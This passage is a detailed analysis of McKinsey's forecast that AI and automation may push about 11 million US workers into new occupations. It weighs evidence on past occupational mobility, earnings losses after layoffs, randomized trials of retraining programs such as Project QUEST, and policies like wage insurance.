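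If Neely's time limits are right, the six-month row shows about the longest training a direct pathway can involve, and the two-year row shows about the longest for a winding one. The clerk in the six-month row would still count as losing no income, because McKinsey appears to leave out wages lost during training.

Retraining is a much better investment for a clerk who has already been laid off, though the clerk may have no savings left to live on. If the only other offer pays $28,000, training for six months means giving up $14,000 in wages instead of $18,000, and the clerk gains $14,000 a year afterward instead of $6,000. Evening classes let people keep earning while they train, but they take longer and are difficult for people whose shifts change every week.

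Survey evidence also shows that time and money are the main obstacles. McKinsey's *The upskilling imperative* presents results from the company's American Opportunity Survey. Becker's Hospital Review's *The skill gap is holding back the workforce* reports that 42 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey were interested in learning new skills, and that this group most often named the time commitment and the cost of education as hurdles. Interest was highest among the youngest adults, at 63 percent. Most respondents overall expressed no interest, and a cheaper course might make no difference to them.

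Catlin and Kutcher suggest that governments offer subsidized education and tax incentives for retraining. Free tuition would help, but in the example above it wouldn't replace any of the $18,000. A tax incentive would do even less for a low-paid worker who owes little income tax and would have to wait until the following year to claim it. They also propose apprenticeships, which address the problem better because an apprentice earns a wage while learning. Whether any of this training raises later earnings is a separate question, which researchers have studied in trials for decades.

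Employers also offer training that workers don't take up. Shift Project's *Earning and Learning in the U.S. Service Sector*, which draws on a fall 2025 survey of about 5,300 people at 144 large service employers, notes that little is known about what keeps workers out of employer-sponsored programs. Many of the workers who McKinsey estimates may need new occupations have jobs at large service companies, so a proposal that relies on employers to provide the courses should allow for low attendance.

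### Finding out which moves are possible

A cashier can't move into an occupation she has never heard of, and most workers know about only a handful of jobs that their relatives and friends do. McKinsey's model, by contrast, can compare every declining occupation with every growing one.

*Pivots Without Pathways* (Fuller, McKittrick and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-year Harvard study of how low-wage workers and community college students move between jobs. The study combined the survey of low-wage workers with interviews and focus groups that also included career coaches. According to CC Daily's *The importance of career guidance* (2026), the study surveyed 264 students.

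The study found that nearly half of job moves were sideways or a reaction to events, such as the pandemic or a need to care for a relative. People had plenty of career information online but didn't trust it, partly because of misleading job postings and automated hiring systems. Fuller and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting the information and acting on it. A packer in Ohio who reads a list of growing occupations still won't know which course to take or whether the local factory will hire people who complete it.

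In the 2025 survey, 31 percent of low-paid workers had received career information from family in the previous six months and 29 percent from friends, compared with 11 percent from teachers and 8 percent from career counselors. Yet teachers had the highest reliability rating of any source, 89 percent among those who had heard from them. Fewer than one in five low-paid workers had received career information from an employer.

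Nearly 62 percent of respondents had used a personal connection to get a job. But relatives and friends tend to know about jobs like their own. If a cashier's friends are cashiers and packers, their advice leads the cashier from one declining occupation to another. The 2026 report adds that referrals and endorsements from inside a company increasingly decide who advances as more employers use AI in hiring, which would make it even harder for an outsider to change fields.

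Many workers also seem to overestimate how ready they are. Nearly 63 percent believed they had, or would soon have, the skills employers want, but fewer than 45 percent could name employers in the field they hoped to enter. Only about half had enough time to consider different careers. Fuller and colleagues found that people with more time and more sources of information were more often on a path toward the career they wanted. Ambition could explain these correlations as easily as information could, since determined workers make time and ask more people.

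Low pay makes all of this harder. In the 2026 report, workers who couldn't meet their basic needs put immediate income ahead of long-term prospects, and wages, schedules and commutes affected whether they could look for a better job. Many others weren't looking. Sixty-two percent of the low-wage workers surveyed were satisfied with their jobs, so many may not consider a new occupation until their current one is already shrinking.

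Catlin and Kutcher want colleges and training agencies to publish what their graduates earn. Research that Fuller and colleagues cite gives this some support. Community college students with no prior labor market information often overestimated salaries by about 13 percent, and in another study, students who received accurate figures were more likely to switch to a better-paid field. More than a third of the low-wage workers in the 2025 survey also wanted more information about pay. But if interpreting the information is the harder problem, as the 2026 report argues, publishing earnings will mostly help people who already know how to use the figures.

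Coaches can fill that gap, but there are too few of them. The coaches the Harvard team interviewed said they had high caseloads and lacked the labor market data they needed to advise clients. Many also spent time helping clients find housing, childcare and health coverage. Even if each coach could guide 200 people a year through a change of occupation, the 1.1 million workers a year in McKinsey's base case would need 5,500 coaches doing only that work.

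## What records of past career changes show

McKinsey's comparison of its forecast with the past counts only moves between occupational groups, which it expects to average 770,000 a year. Catlin and Kutcher say that is 3.6 times the historical rate, which implies a historical average of about 215,000 a year.

These moves make up 7.7 million of the 11 million over ten years, or 70 percent. If the share were the same in McKinsey's other scenarios, the yearly number would range from 420,000 to 1.12 million, about two to five times the past rate.

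### Gross moves and net shifts

Surveys of individual workers show far more movement than McKinsey's historical average of 215,000 a year. *Rising Occupational and Industry Mobility in the United States*, by Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii (2008), used a survey that followed the same American families from 1968 to 1997. Each year, on average, about 18 percent of the men in the sample changed detailed occupation, and about 13 percent moved between broad groups. Thirteen percent of today's workforce would be more than 20 million people. Men in those decades may have changed occupations more often than workers do now, but even a tenth of that 20 million would be almost ten times McKinsey's average.

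The 215,000 is therefore almost certainly a net figure. Gross mobility is the number of people who change group. The net shift is what remains after moves in opposite directions cancel out. If 500 cashiers become office clerks in a year and 480 clerks become cashiers, 980 people have changed group but the net shift is only 20. A net shift can also happen without anyone changing group, as when 20 clerks retire and 20 school leavers start work as nursing aides.

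On this reading, some groups together lose 770,000 jobs a year while others grow. Office, sales and transportation work employs between 45 and 50 million people, so a loss of 7.7 million over ten years would be about one job in six. That is within the range of the earlier estimates for office work.

If the forecast refers to net moves, it is less alarming in one respect, because much of the shift could come from people who already change fields each year going into different ones. Going from 215,000 to 770,000 net moves a year takes another 555,000, which is less than 3 percent of gross moves if there are 20 million a year and 28 percent if there are 2 million.

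Much of the usual movement between occupations is probably between jobs with few entry requirements, such as cashier and warehouse worker. McKinsey expects both kinds of work to decline, so a cashier who changes fields as readily as cashiers have in the past may end up in another shrinking occupation.

### The 8.6 million shifts from 2019 to 2022

McKinsey's 2023 report on generative AI counted 8.6 million occupational shifts between 2019 and 2022, or almost 2.9 million a year. The 2026 report puts similar moves at about 788,000 a year for the same period, according to Gioino.

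The two numbers probably differ mainly in their level of detail. The larger one covers shifts between occupations, while the smaller one covers only shifts between groups of occupations. A waiter who became a cook would affect only the larger number, since both jobs are in food preparation and serving.

About 2.4 million of the 8.6 million pandemic shifts, or 27 percent, crossed groups, based on 788,000 a year over three years. In the forecast for 2035, about 70 percent do. If McKinsey used the same definitions both times, most of the pandemic shifts were between related jobs, and the forecast ones would take people much further from the work they know.

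But the definitions probably differ. The 2023 report described the 8.6 million shifts as 50 percent more than in the previous three years, which implies about 1.9 million shifts a year even before the pandemic. The 11 million is only 1.1 million a year, so if both figures measured the same thing, McKinsey would be forecasting a slowdown.

The length of the period may explain this. An occupation that shrinks for three years and then recovers adds to a three-year count but not to a comparison of 2025 with 2035. Sampling errors also make employment in hundreds of small occupations appear to rise or fall, which inflates the yearly rate more over three years than over ten. The multiple of 3.6 may be right for shifts between groups, but applying it to career changes in general would be a mistake.

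Ramírez and colleagues write that the change may require "the largest and most sustained workforce transformation in US history". Richard Florida told Gioino that similar shifts have happened before, in farming and manufacturing. The share of Americans working in manufacturing stayed below 40 percent even during the Second World War, so Florida's figure of 50 or 60 percent is too high.

Farming is the better example of a large shift between occupations. Farm employment fell by more than 2 million in the 1940s, or over 4 percent of everyone employed in 1940. McKinsey's 7.7 million is about 4.5 percent of current employment, so the shift over the coming decade would be the largest in absolute numbers but roughly equal to that of the 1940s as a share of employment. The move out of farm work also continued for most of a century.

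### The comparison with the pandemic

Gioino reports that McKinsey observed no lasting damage from workers changing fields between 2019 and 2022. That sounds reassuring, because they did so at a slightly higher yearly rate than McKinsey now forecasts. Catlin and Kutcher are more cautious, because the pandemic surge lasted only a year or two and they expect the coming one to last at least a decade.

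If two of the three years were exceptional and the third was normal, the shift in each exceptional year was close to 1.1 million. The labor market has therefore absorbed a faster pace than the base case, but only briefly. The total for the coming decade would be more than three times the total for those three years.

The economy as a whole recovered quickly, with unemployment falling from almost 15 percent in April 2020 to below 4 percent two years later. But some workers may not have recovered, and the results of the official survey of displaced workers are less encouraging.

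In this survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people aged 20 or over as displaced if they lost or left a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. The survey's main results cover those who had held the job for at least three years. McKinsey instead uses "displacement" to mean a fall in the demand for labor.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed* (2020) describes the job market just before the pandemic. Two years later, the bureau found that only 65.2 percent of people who lost jobs between 2019 and 2021 were working again. This drop is weak evidence of damage from the pandemic itself, because the share has stayed at about two-thirds since then, and the unusually strong job market of 2019 may be the exception. The survey also leaves out the many people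 who changed fields in those years by choosing to leave for better pay.

The pandemic may be a poor guide to future career changes, mainly because workers then had more choice. In early 2022 there were nearly two job openings for every unemployed person. WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits professionals, reported from official data that openings had fallen to 6.5 million by December 2025. That was fewer than the number of unemployed people. Households in 2020 and 2021 also had emergency payments and extended unemployment benefits to live on while they looked for work.

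The jobs available to people changing careers were also different during the pandemic. Warehouses and delivery companies hired hundreds of thousands of people, and a waiter could start there within days. McKinsey now expects transportation and logistics to shrink, and many of the growing jobs require a credential.

### How much retirement could absorb

An occupation can shrink without forcing anyone out if enough workers retire and employers don't replace them. If 2 percent of workers retire each year, about 18 percent will have left after ten years. In the earlier example, that would be just enough to reduce the number of records clerks from 1 million to 820,000, so none of the 180,000 clerks whom the model counts as movers would have to find a new occupation.

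The table shows the share of workers who would still have to leave for other reasons.

| Fall in employment over ten years | If 2% retire each year | If 3% retire each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None |
| 18% | None | None |
| 30% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 32% | 24% |

Retirements could fully offset a mild decline in an occupation, but many mail sorters would still have to look for work because McKinsey expects demand for them to fall by more than half. If every declining occupation shrank by 30 percent and 2 percent of workers retired each year, about 4.3 million of the 11 million would still have to change occupations.

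The speed of job cuts also matters. If an insurer cuts 18 percent of its clerks in two years, retirements cover only 4 percentage points, and the other 14 percent lose their jobs, even though retirements over ten years would have covered the full cut.

The 11 million may well include such retirements, since McKinsey's published definitions don't mention subtracting them and its 2023 netting rule didn't do so.

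This problem affects the comparison with the past less. If neither the 770,000 nor the 215,000 subtracts retirements, the ratio between them can still fairly measure how much faster the mix of work would change.

### Ordinary turnover

Employers hired 5.3 million people in December 2025, and another 5.3 million left or lost a job, according to official figures reported by WorldatWork. At that rate, more than 60 million jobs end each year, almost 60 times the number of workers who may need new occupations each year in McKinsey's base case (1.1 million).

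Most of this turnover doesn't help a shrinking occupation adjust. A clerk who moves from one insurer to another leaves one job open and fills another, so the number of clerks looking for clerical work stays the same. Turnover helps only when people leave the occupation or fewer newcomers enter it.

*The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Guido Matias Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and colleagues, 2020) tracked individual workers using four decades of data from the monthly US household survey. It found that routine jobs declined mainly because people without work became less likely to enter them, and much less because more routine workers left.

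If that pattern continues, many of the 11 million moves will never take place as moves by individual people.

Turnover may absorb fewer job cuts in the coming years than it did before. Gioino reports McKinsey's finding that workers change employers less often than in the late 1990s and early 2000s, apart from a short surge during the pandemic. The labor market data company Revelio Labs' *RPLS Jobs Report* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire environment" in which attrition is trending down and older workers stay in their jobs longer. If older workers keep staying longer, employers that want to cut staff will have fewer departures to rely on and will have to lay off more people.

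### What losing a job costs

Experienced workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs usually earn less for many years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used administrative records from Pennsylvania to compare long-serving workers who left struggling firms with similar workers who stayed in their jobs. Over the long term, those who left lost an average of 25 percent of their yearly earnings. Their pay had begun to fall behind before they left, and even those who found work at similar firms had large losses.

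In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records to follow men for up to 20 years after a mass layoff. All had worked for their employer for at least three years. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Both figures discount later losses at 5 percent a year.

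For the clerk earning $36,000 in the earlier example, those losses would be about $50,000 and $101,000. Even the smaller loss is more than the $39,000 the clerk could gain over ten years from six months of successful retraining. So the state of the economy at the time of the layoff may matter as much as the quality of the pathway.

Christopher Huckfeldt found in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (2022) that the cost of losing a job falls mainly on workers whose next job is in a lower-skill occupation. An administrative assistant who becomes a project manager after a layoff could do well, while those who become cashiers would account for most of the average loss.

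These studies are less informative about cashiers and packers, many of whom haven't spent years with one employer. A worker with 15 years at a steel mill may have earned more than any other local employer would pay, but a cashier earning the going rate has less pay to lose.

### The official surveys of displaced workers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) covers people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025. By January 2026, nearly two-thirds were working again and roughly a fifth were still looking. The rest, 17 percent of the men and 14.3 percent of the women, had left the labor force, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work.

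The re-employment rate depends on the economy. It was only 61 percent in a weaker job market, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sixty-one percent of workers displaced in 2011–2013 were reemployed in January 2014* (2014). All these surveys include people who lost a job only weeks earlier, so they understate how many eventually find work.

The previous survey, from January 2024, has more detail on pay. Among people who had lost a full-time job and found another full-time job, 62 percent earned at least as much as before. If about two-thirds of those who lost full-time jobs were working again, at most about four in ten were back in full-time work at their old pay or better.

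The 38 percent is far above the roughly 3 percent of transitions that some press coverage of McKinsey's report describes as moves into lower-paid work. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the lower one probably compares typical pay in two occupations, and many people in the survey stayed in the same occupation. But the gap is so large that the share of the 11 million who would earn less after a forced move is very unlikely to be as low as 3 percent. At 38 percent, about 4.2 million people would earn less, compared with 305,000 at the lower rate.

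About 2.6 million workers who had held their jobs for at least three years lost them from 2021 to 2023, or some 870,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* news release from the January 2024 survey. If employers also laid off all 1.1 million people a year in McKinsey's base case, and all of them had been in their jobs that long, the number of such layoffs would more than double.

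Neither condition is likely to hold, because retirement and reduced hiring can absorb many of the job cuts. The survey also doesn't show how many of the current layoffs are due to automation. In 37.5 percent of cases, the employer had abolished the position or shift. Layoffs caused by automation would most often fall into this category, but it also includes layoffs caused by a reorganization or a lost contract.

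### Following workers in declining occupations

Layoff studies cover only people who have already lost a job, so they overstate the average harm of being in a shrinking occupation. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the situation McKinsey describes. It follows Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013, whether or not they lost their jobs. It compares those whose occupations later lost a large part of their employment with workers who had similar characteristics, including measured cognitive skills, but whose occupations didn't decline in the same way.

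Over the 28 years, occupational decline reduced average total earnings by no more than 2 to 5 percent. Workers who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost up to 8 to 11 percent. The losses came from lower pay while employed, fewer years in work, and more time in unemployment and retraining.

| Workers in declining occupations | Share of 28-year earnings lost | Equivalent in years of average earnings |
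|---|---|---|
| All | 2–5% | 0.6–1.4 |
| Those initially paid least in their occupation | 8–11% | 2.2–3.1 |

Over a whole career, the average loss is modest for most people. For those at the bottom, it is as large as the loss after an American mass layoff, but the comparison is rough because the Swedish figures are undiscounted and cover a longer period.

Slow decline gives people time to retire, retrain or find other work before their employer has to cut jobs. McKinsey's forecast covers ten years and the Swedish study almost three times as long, so the costs per worker would probably be higher if the forecast is right. Sweden also gives unemployed workers more help than the United States does. For both reasons, 2 to 5 percent is probably an optimistic figure for the 11 million.

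McKinsey gives every mail sorter the same pathway rating, but the Swedish results suggest that the lowest-paid sorters are likely to lose much more than the highest-paid.

### When automation affects the next move

Automation can reduce a worker's income without causing job loss, by making promotions and better jobs harder to reach. Maria Petrova, Gregor Schubert, Bledi Taska and Pinar Yildirim studied this effect using about 16 million résumés of people who changed jobs at least once between 2000 and 2016, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Schubert gives the example of a barista, who can expect to earn much more over a career than a lifetime of barista's pay because many baristas later move into office work.

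Knowledge at Wharton's *Automation doesn't just cut jobs* reports that one additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced expected lifetime earnings by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. About a third of the decline came from a lower chance of moving into better-paid work. The percentage is more useful than the dollar figure, because together they imply expected earnings of only $224,000. That is far less than most people earn in a lifetime, so the calculation must cover a shorter period or discount later earnings heavily.

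In the Brookings article *Robotization and occupational mobility*, the same researchers argue that anxiety about automation makes more sense once these lost career prospects are counted. McKinsey's estimate leaves them out. It doesn't include, for example, a packer who stays in that job until 2035 but never gets the promotion to supervisor that used to come after ten years.

AI raises the same question about office careers, because much of what it does well is work people do early on. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where workers learn by doing tasks and some later become managers. If machines take over the tasks, people have fewer chances to learn, but cheaper machines can also make the economy more productive.

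In the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, an economy with a high capacity for learning can settle into either of two stable states. Cheaper automation increases learning and makes society better off if people already learn a lot, but it can push the economy into a "human-capital trap" if they learn little. The best policy in the model taxes profits from automation and subsidizes spending on maintaining the frontier of tasks, both at the same rate. The result is theoretical and can't by itself show which state the United States is heading for.

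*On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, November 2026) uses more detailed evidence on actual careers, drawn from LinkedIn profiles supplied by Revelio Labs. It combines these with a model in which young people choose a first occupation partly for what it will teach them. The profiles show that young workers move quickly into better-paid, less routine jobs during their first ten years of work. For example, a financial analyst may learn the skills needed to become a financial manager.

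In the calibrated model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder. One possible cause is a shortage of experienced people. If banks automate much of their analysts' work and hire fewer analysts, fewer people will be ready to manage a finance department ten years later. Managers then become more expensive, which gives banks a stronger reason to automate some of the managers' work too.

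This is a problem for McKinsey's forecast of growth in management. The pathway from analyst to manager could rate well on today's skills even as trained analysts become scarce. McKinsey would also need to know whether employers respond to the shortage by training people in some other way, raising managers' pay, or automating the job.

Gaur also finds that young people's choice of first occupation can reduce the harm from automation. When automation lowers the rewards of an occupation, fewer young people enter it. The remaining workers become scarcer, which limits the fall in their pay and spreads the gains from automation more evenly across people with different skills. This adjustment works mainly through new entrants, so it would take years and would help a 45-year-old clerk much less.

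## What trials of retraining programs show

About 9.4 million of the 11 million workers have no easier route than the pathways McKinsey calls "winding" and "unpaved", which depend largely on whether training works in mid-career. Ordinary federal training has a poor record, but a few intensive programs, each focused on one industry, have raised participants' earnings substantially for years.

The most reliable evidence comes from randomized trials. People who sign up for training are often more determined than those who don't, and many enroll after a fall in earnings that would have reversed anyway. A trial avoids both problems by choosing among applicants at random and comparing the later earnings of those who got a place and those who didn't.

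### General federal training

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 provides most federally funded help for job seekers. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analyzes about 23 million completed periods of participation in the act's programs. Only about 5 percent included training. The rest consisted of lighter help, such as job matching and career advice.

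The act's two main programs, one for disadvantaged adults and one for people who have lost stable jobs, reach about 500,000 people a year. About 200,000 of them receive training vouchers, which cost $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. That may pay for a truck-driving course, but it would cover little of a nursing degree.

In their review of earlier research, Jacobs and Canedy report that randomized trials of federal training found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) calls the record mixed, with few cases of large and lasting gains. That wording is safer than Jacobs and Canedy's, because a trial with too few participants can miss a small benefit. However, a small benefit would not help many people move along an unpaved pathway.

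Seventy percent of recent participants had a job within a year of leaving the federal programs. Without a control group, that figure doesn't show whether the programs helped, since many of these people would have found work anyway.

The voucher system may be part of the problem. A laid-off cashier can choose among more than 75,000 courses but has no comparable data on how earlier students fared. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of participants end up in low-paid support jobs with little career growth, such as nursing assistant.

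### Programs built around one industry

The organizers of sectoral programs, usually community groups, pick an industry with good local job prospects, find out which skills its employers need, and train people for those jobs. They also help participants stay in the course, find work and keep it.

Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomized evaluations of such programs, with 6,465 participants in total. The table adds the latest results for Project QUEST, which trains people in San Antonio for health care jobs. Those results come from Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST*.

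| Evaluation | Participants | Length of training | Gain in yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Low-income adults in three programs | 2 to about 20 weeks where known | 29% in year 2 |
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults with four providers | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% in year 2, 11% in years 5–6 |
| Year Up | People aged 18–24 with a high school diploma or equivalent | 1 year, half of it an internship | 39% in year 2, 34% in year 5 |
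| Project QUEST | Low-income adults, mostly Hispanic women | 23 months on average | 15–20% in years 9–14 |

These percentages compare everyone who was offered a place with everyone who wasn't, including people who dropped out and people who found training elsewhere. In the QUEST trial, 42 percent of the control group earned a health care certificate within six years, compared with 68 percent of the QUEST group. The trial therefore measures how much QUEST adds to the training people can get without it.

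The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of participants working in the industries it targeted. Two of its providers began by placing many people in jobs quickly and later trained more of them first. Katz and colleagues take the results of that change as suggestive evidence that the training itself matters, beyond screening and help finding a job.

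Three of the four WorkAdvance providers raised participants' earnings by 12 to 26 percent in the second year, but the fourth, which trained people for environmental cleanup work in New York, had little effect. All four followed the same plan, so a government that adopted it could not count on similar earnings gains.

### Two years of training in San Antonio

QUEST is the best test of a winding pathway, which according to Neely takes up to two years of retraining. Participants enroll full-time at a community college, attend weekly counseling, and get help with tuition and remedial classes. The program costs about $14,400 per person in 2022 dollars.

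In years 9 to 14 after the lottery, the QUEST group earned about $6,000 a year more than the control group. The clerk in the earlier example would get the same raise but would still be behind ten years after starting two years of full-time training. QUEST participants came out ahead partly because their earnings fell only modestly during the course, while a worker who left a steady full-time job to train would lose more income.

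The San Antonio Report, a local news site, puts the average gain at $54,000 over the 14 years. Participants who enrolled between the ages of 35 and 64 gained nearly $139,000, so the younger ones must have gained much less than the average. This is encouraging for mid-career workers, but the trial had only 410 people, so the results by age are imprecise. Jacobs and Canedy found the opposite pattern in the federal records, where older participants succeeded less often. Those records cover far more people but have no randomly chosen control group.

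The San Antonio Report also gives a return of 234 percent on the money spent per participant. A more cautious calculation by Social Programs That Work includes the cost of the extra college courses that participants took. In that calculation, earnings gains over 11 years exceeded total costs by $17,416 per person. However, the trial covered only one city and one industry, and the estimates for years 13 and 14 were not statistically significant.

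### Workers who lost jobs to imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 and let lapse in 2022, paid for training and living allowances for workers displaced by foreign competition. Its participants had lost their jobs because of a lasting change in the economy, and in that respect they resemble the 11 million more than most people in the sectoral trials do.

Early studies found little benefit. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes a 2012 evaluation in which the research company Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings but hadn't made up for the time they spent out of work while training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, not counting any benefit from freer trade.

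The economist Benjamin Hyman found a much more favorable result in 2018, using 20 years of census data. Workers had to petition the Labor Department for help, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others did from the same industry. Whether a worker got help therefore depended partly on which investigator handled the case, and Hyman used this luck in place of a lottery. Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during the course but earned $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industries and to move to places with better jobs.

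Hyman's estimate is probably the better guide because it allows more time for training to pay off and its comparison is less likely to reflect differences between the workers. Strictly, though, it applies to borderline cases, where approval depends on how lenient the investigator is. The gains also faded over time in states where training was short, which is a reason not to rely on quick courses.

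The program's limited reach limited how much it could help. Officials approved none of the 26 petitions filed in its first six years. Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, according to research that Leibenluft cites. But from 2004 to 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

### Workers in AI-exposed occupations

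*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied federal trainees whose previous occupations involved many tasks that AI could perform, matching each trainee with a similar person who had received only job search help. The most common backgrounds in the most exposed group included customer service, cashier and office work, which McKinsey expects to shrink.

Training raised the pay of workers from highly exposed occupations by about $1,470 a quarter, or roughly 14 percent. Workers from less exposed occupations gained about a third more. Their results are also relevant to McKinsey's forecast because the least exposed trainees included packagers, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), and McKinsey expects packagers' jobs to decline too.

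A revised version of the study by Hyman and colleagues, with data through 2024, shows that the gain for highly exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. The researchers attribute this mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI. Learning to work with AI contributed less. In the 2025 version, trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than highly exposed workers as a whole.

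That result casts some doubt on McKinsey's example of an administrative assistant who becomes a project manager, since AI agents put project managers' jobs at some risk too. But the penalty is an average, and trainees who aimed for AI-intensive work still earned about $1,040 a quarter more than their matches.

These gains are large compared with those in earlier research, and there are reasons to expect smaller ones in future. Caseworkers decide who gets the training, rather than assigning it at random, and if they favor promising candidates, the comparison overstates the benefit. The two groups did have similar earnings beforehand, which is reassuring because the researchers hadn't matched people on earnings. But the records cover only three quarters after people leave the program, and the best results came when employers were unusually short of staff.

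A good retraining program may work even in a weak job market. WorkAdvance enrolled people from 2011 to 2013, when unemployment was still high. Per Scholas, its information technology provider in New York, raised its participants' earnings by 26 percent in the second year. Per Scholas had raised earnings by 35 percent for people who joined around 2004. Employers' involvement may have helped its graduates find jobs when there were fewer openings.

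Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic than Hyman and colleagues, partly because they measure whether participants moved into less routine work, which older forms of automation were less likely to replace. Among all participants in the federal programs, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. More than three-quarters of those who trained earned more afterward, but only 39 percent moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29 percent to work with fewer routine manual ones.

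Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the rise in pay was a recovery from an unusually bad period, since trainees had earned only about half as much as other participants before they enrolled. Hyman and colleagues deal with this problem better by comparing trainees with similar job seekers. So training probably raises pay, but often without making the next job safer from automation.

### From a few thousand people to 11 million

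The trials' results apply mainly to people who wanted to train and could pass a selection process. WorkAdvance providers required reading and math skills between sixth- and tenth-grade level, and in one case a high school diploma or its equivalent. Applicants also had to meet conditions such as passing a drug test, and attend interviews and other sessions before enrolling. Because the lottery came after this screening, the results don't show what training would do for people who failed it or never applied.

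If half of the 11 million would pass WorkAdvance's screening and training did nothing for the rest, offering the program to everyone would raise average earnings by 7 percent instead of 14. The gain could be larger if some of those rejected would still benefit, or smaller if many of those eligible didn't want to enroll.

Most sectoral trainees also had no job when they enrolled and had earned little before that. Training therefore has more room to raise their incomes than it would for a payroll clerk with 15 years' experience. For long-serving workers, successful training may only reduce the large earnings losses that usually follow a layoff.

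There are also far too few training places. If all 9.4 million workers without a direct pathway trained over ten years, they would need 940,000 places a year, almost five times the number of federal vouchers, which already go to other people. At QUEST's cost per person, this would cost about $13.5 billion a year, compared with $500 million for the vouchers and $25 billion for Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income college students. If retirements cut the number of people who had to change occupation to 4.3 million, as in the earlier example, about 370,000 would need training each year, at an annual cost of $5.3 billion.

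San Antonio's attempt to build on QUEST suggests that money isn't the only limit on expanding retraining. Voters approved a sales tax for a citywide program, Ready to Work, which copied several features of QUEST and hired QUEST as one of four contractors. By October 2024 the tax had raised $160 million, but the program had spent less than a third of it. About 9,000 people were in courses and more than 1,500 had found jobs.

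The city wanted 80 percent of graduates in full-time jobs paying at least $15 an hour within six months, but it reached 59 percent in that time and 77 percent within a year. QUEST's rate at six months was 60 percent. These results show that a city can't quickly buy more employer relationships and counselors. They don't prove that QUEST fails at scale, because the city's program was only a few years old and placement rates don't measure the effect on earnings.

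Expansion could also reduce the benefit to each trainee. If a city needs 100 medical assistants, most graduates of a program that trains 50 may find work, but 500 graduates would compete with one another and with people already in the field. The trials compare trainees with a control group and don't count applicants who lost a job to a trainee, so the gain to the workforce as a whole is smaller than the gain measured for trainees.

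Retraining programs may also prepare people for work that machines will soon take over. Truck driving was the most common occupation after federal training, with 16.1 percent of trainees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects transportation work to grow, but McKinsey expects it to decline. One of the successful sectoral programs trained people for clerical jobs in medical offices, and a WorkAdvance provider in Tulsa trained them for transportation jobs. Both raised earnings at the time, but the same courses may not be a good choice for someone who needs a job until 2045. QUEST's nursing courses look safer because they lead to hands-on work that both the Bureau and McKinsey expect to grow.

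### Paying for training

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of job losses "is no excuse" for failing to help workers now. The trials support that argument for some policies more than for others.

Catlin and Kutcher suggest subsidized education, tax incentives for workers, and tax breaks for companies. They also want colleges and training agencies to design courses "backward" from what growing occupations require. That proposal has the best evidence because it is close to what sectoral programs do. A subsidy that workers can spend on any course looks more like the federal vouchers. Tax breaks for companies have a different weakness, since they can reward an employer for training it would have provided anyway.

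Jacobs and Canedy found that apprenticeships had the highest success rate of any federal training. Apprenticeships accounted for just 2 percent of that training in 2023–24. Part of their success may come from selection, because an employer who has to pay an apprentice will choose carefully. Expanding apprenticeships would require many more employers to take part.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays workers part of the income they lose when they take a lower-paid job. Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants a federal version for mid- and late-career workers, arguing that retraining may not fully replace their lost income. It would help a worker who moves from a $50,000 job to a $38,000 one and can't afford to wait for something better.

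Trade Adjustment Assistance offered such a benefit to workers over 50 from 2009, covering up to $10,000 of the gap. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Leibenluft reports that the benefit raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17 percent for two years, but the effect then disappeared. Over four years, it increased total earnings by $18,000. The researchers concluded that it brought the government more revenue than it cost.

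The evidence is strong for people near 50 who lost jobs to trade, but many of the 11 million are low-paid and have less in wages to insure. Wage insurance would do more for experienced, better-paid workers, who are a minority of those McKinsey expects to change occupations. It could also encourage some people to settle for a job below their abilities when a few more months of searching or training would have led to a better one.

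### Income support and whom to help

Third Way also proposes a national minimum for unemployment benefits, wider eligibility, and payments that automatically last longer when layoffs rise. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favors a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Such benefits would replace some of the wages workers lose while they train.

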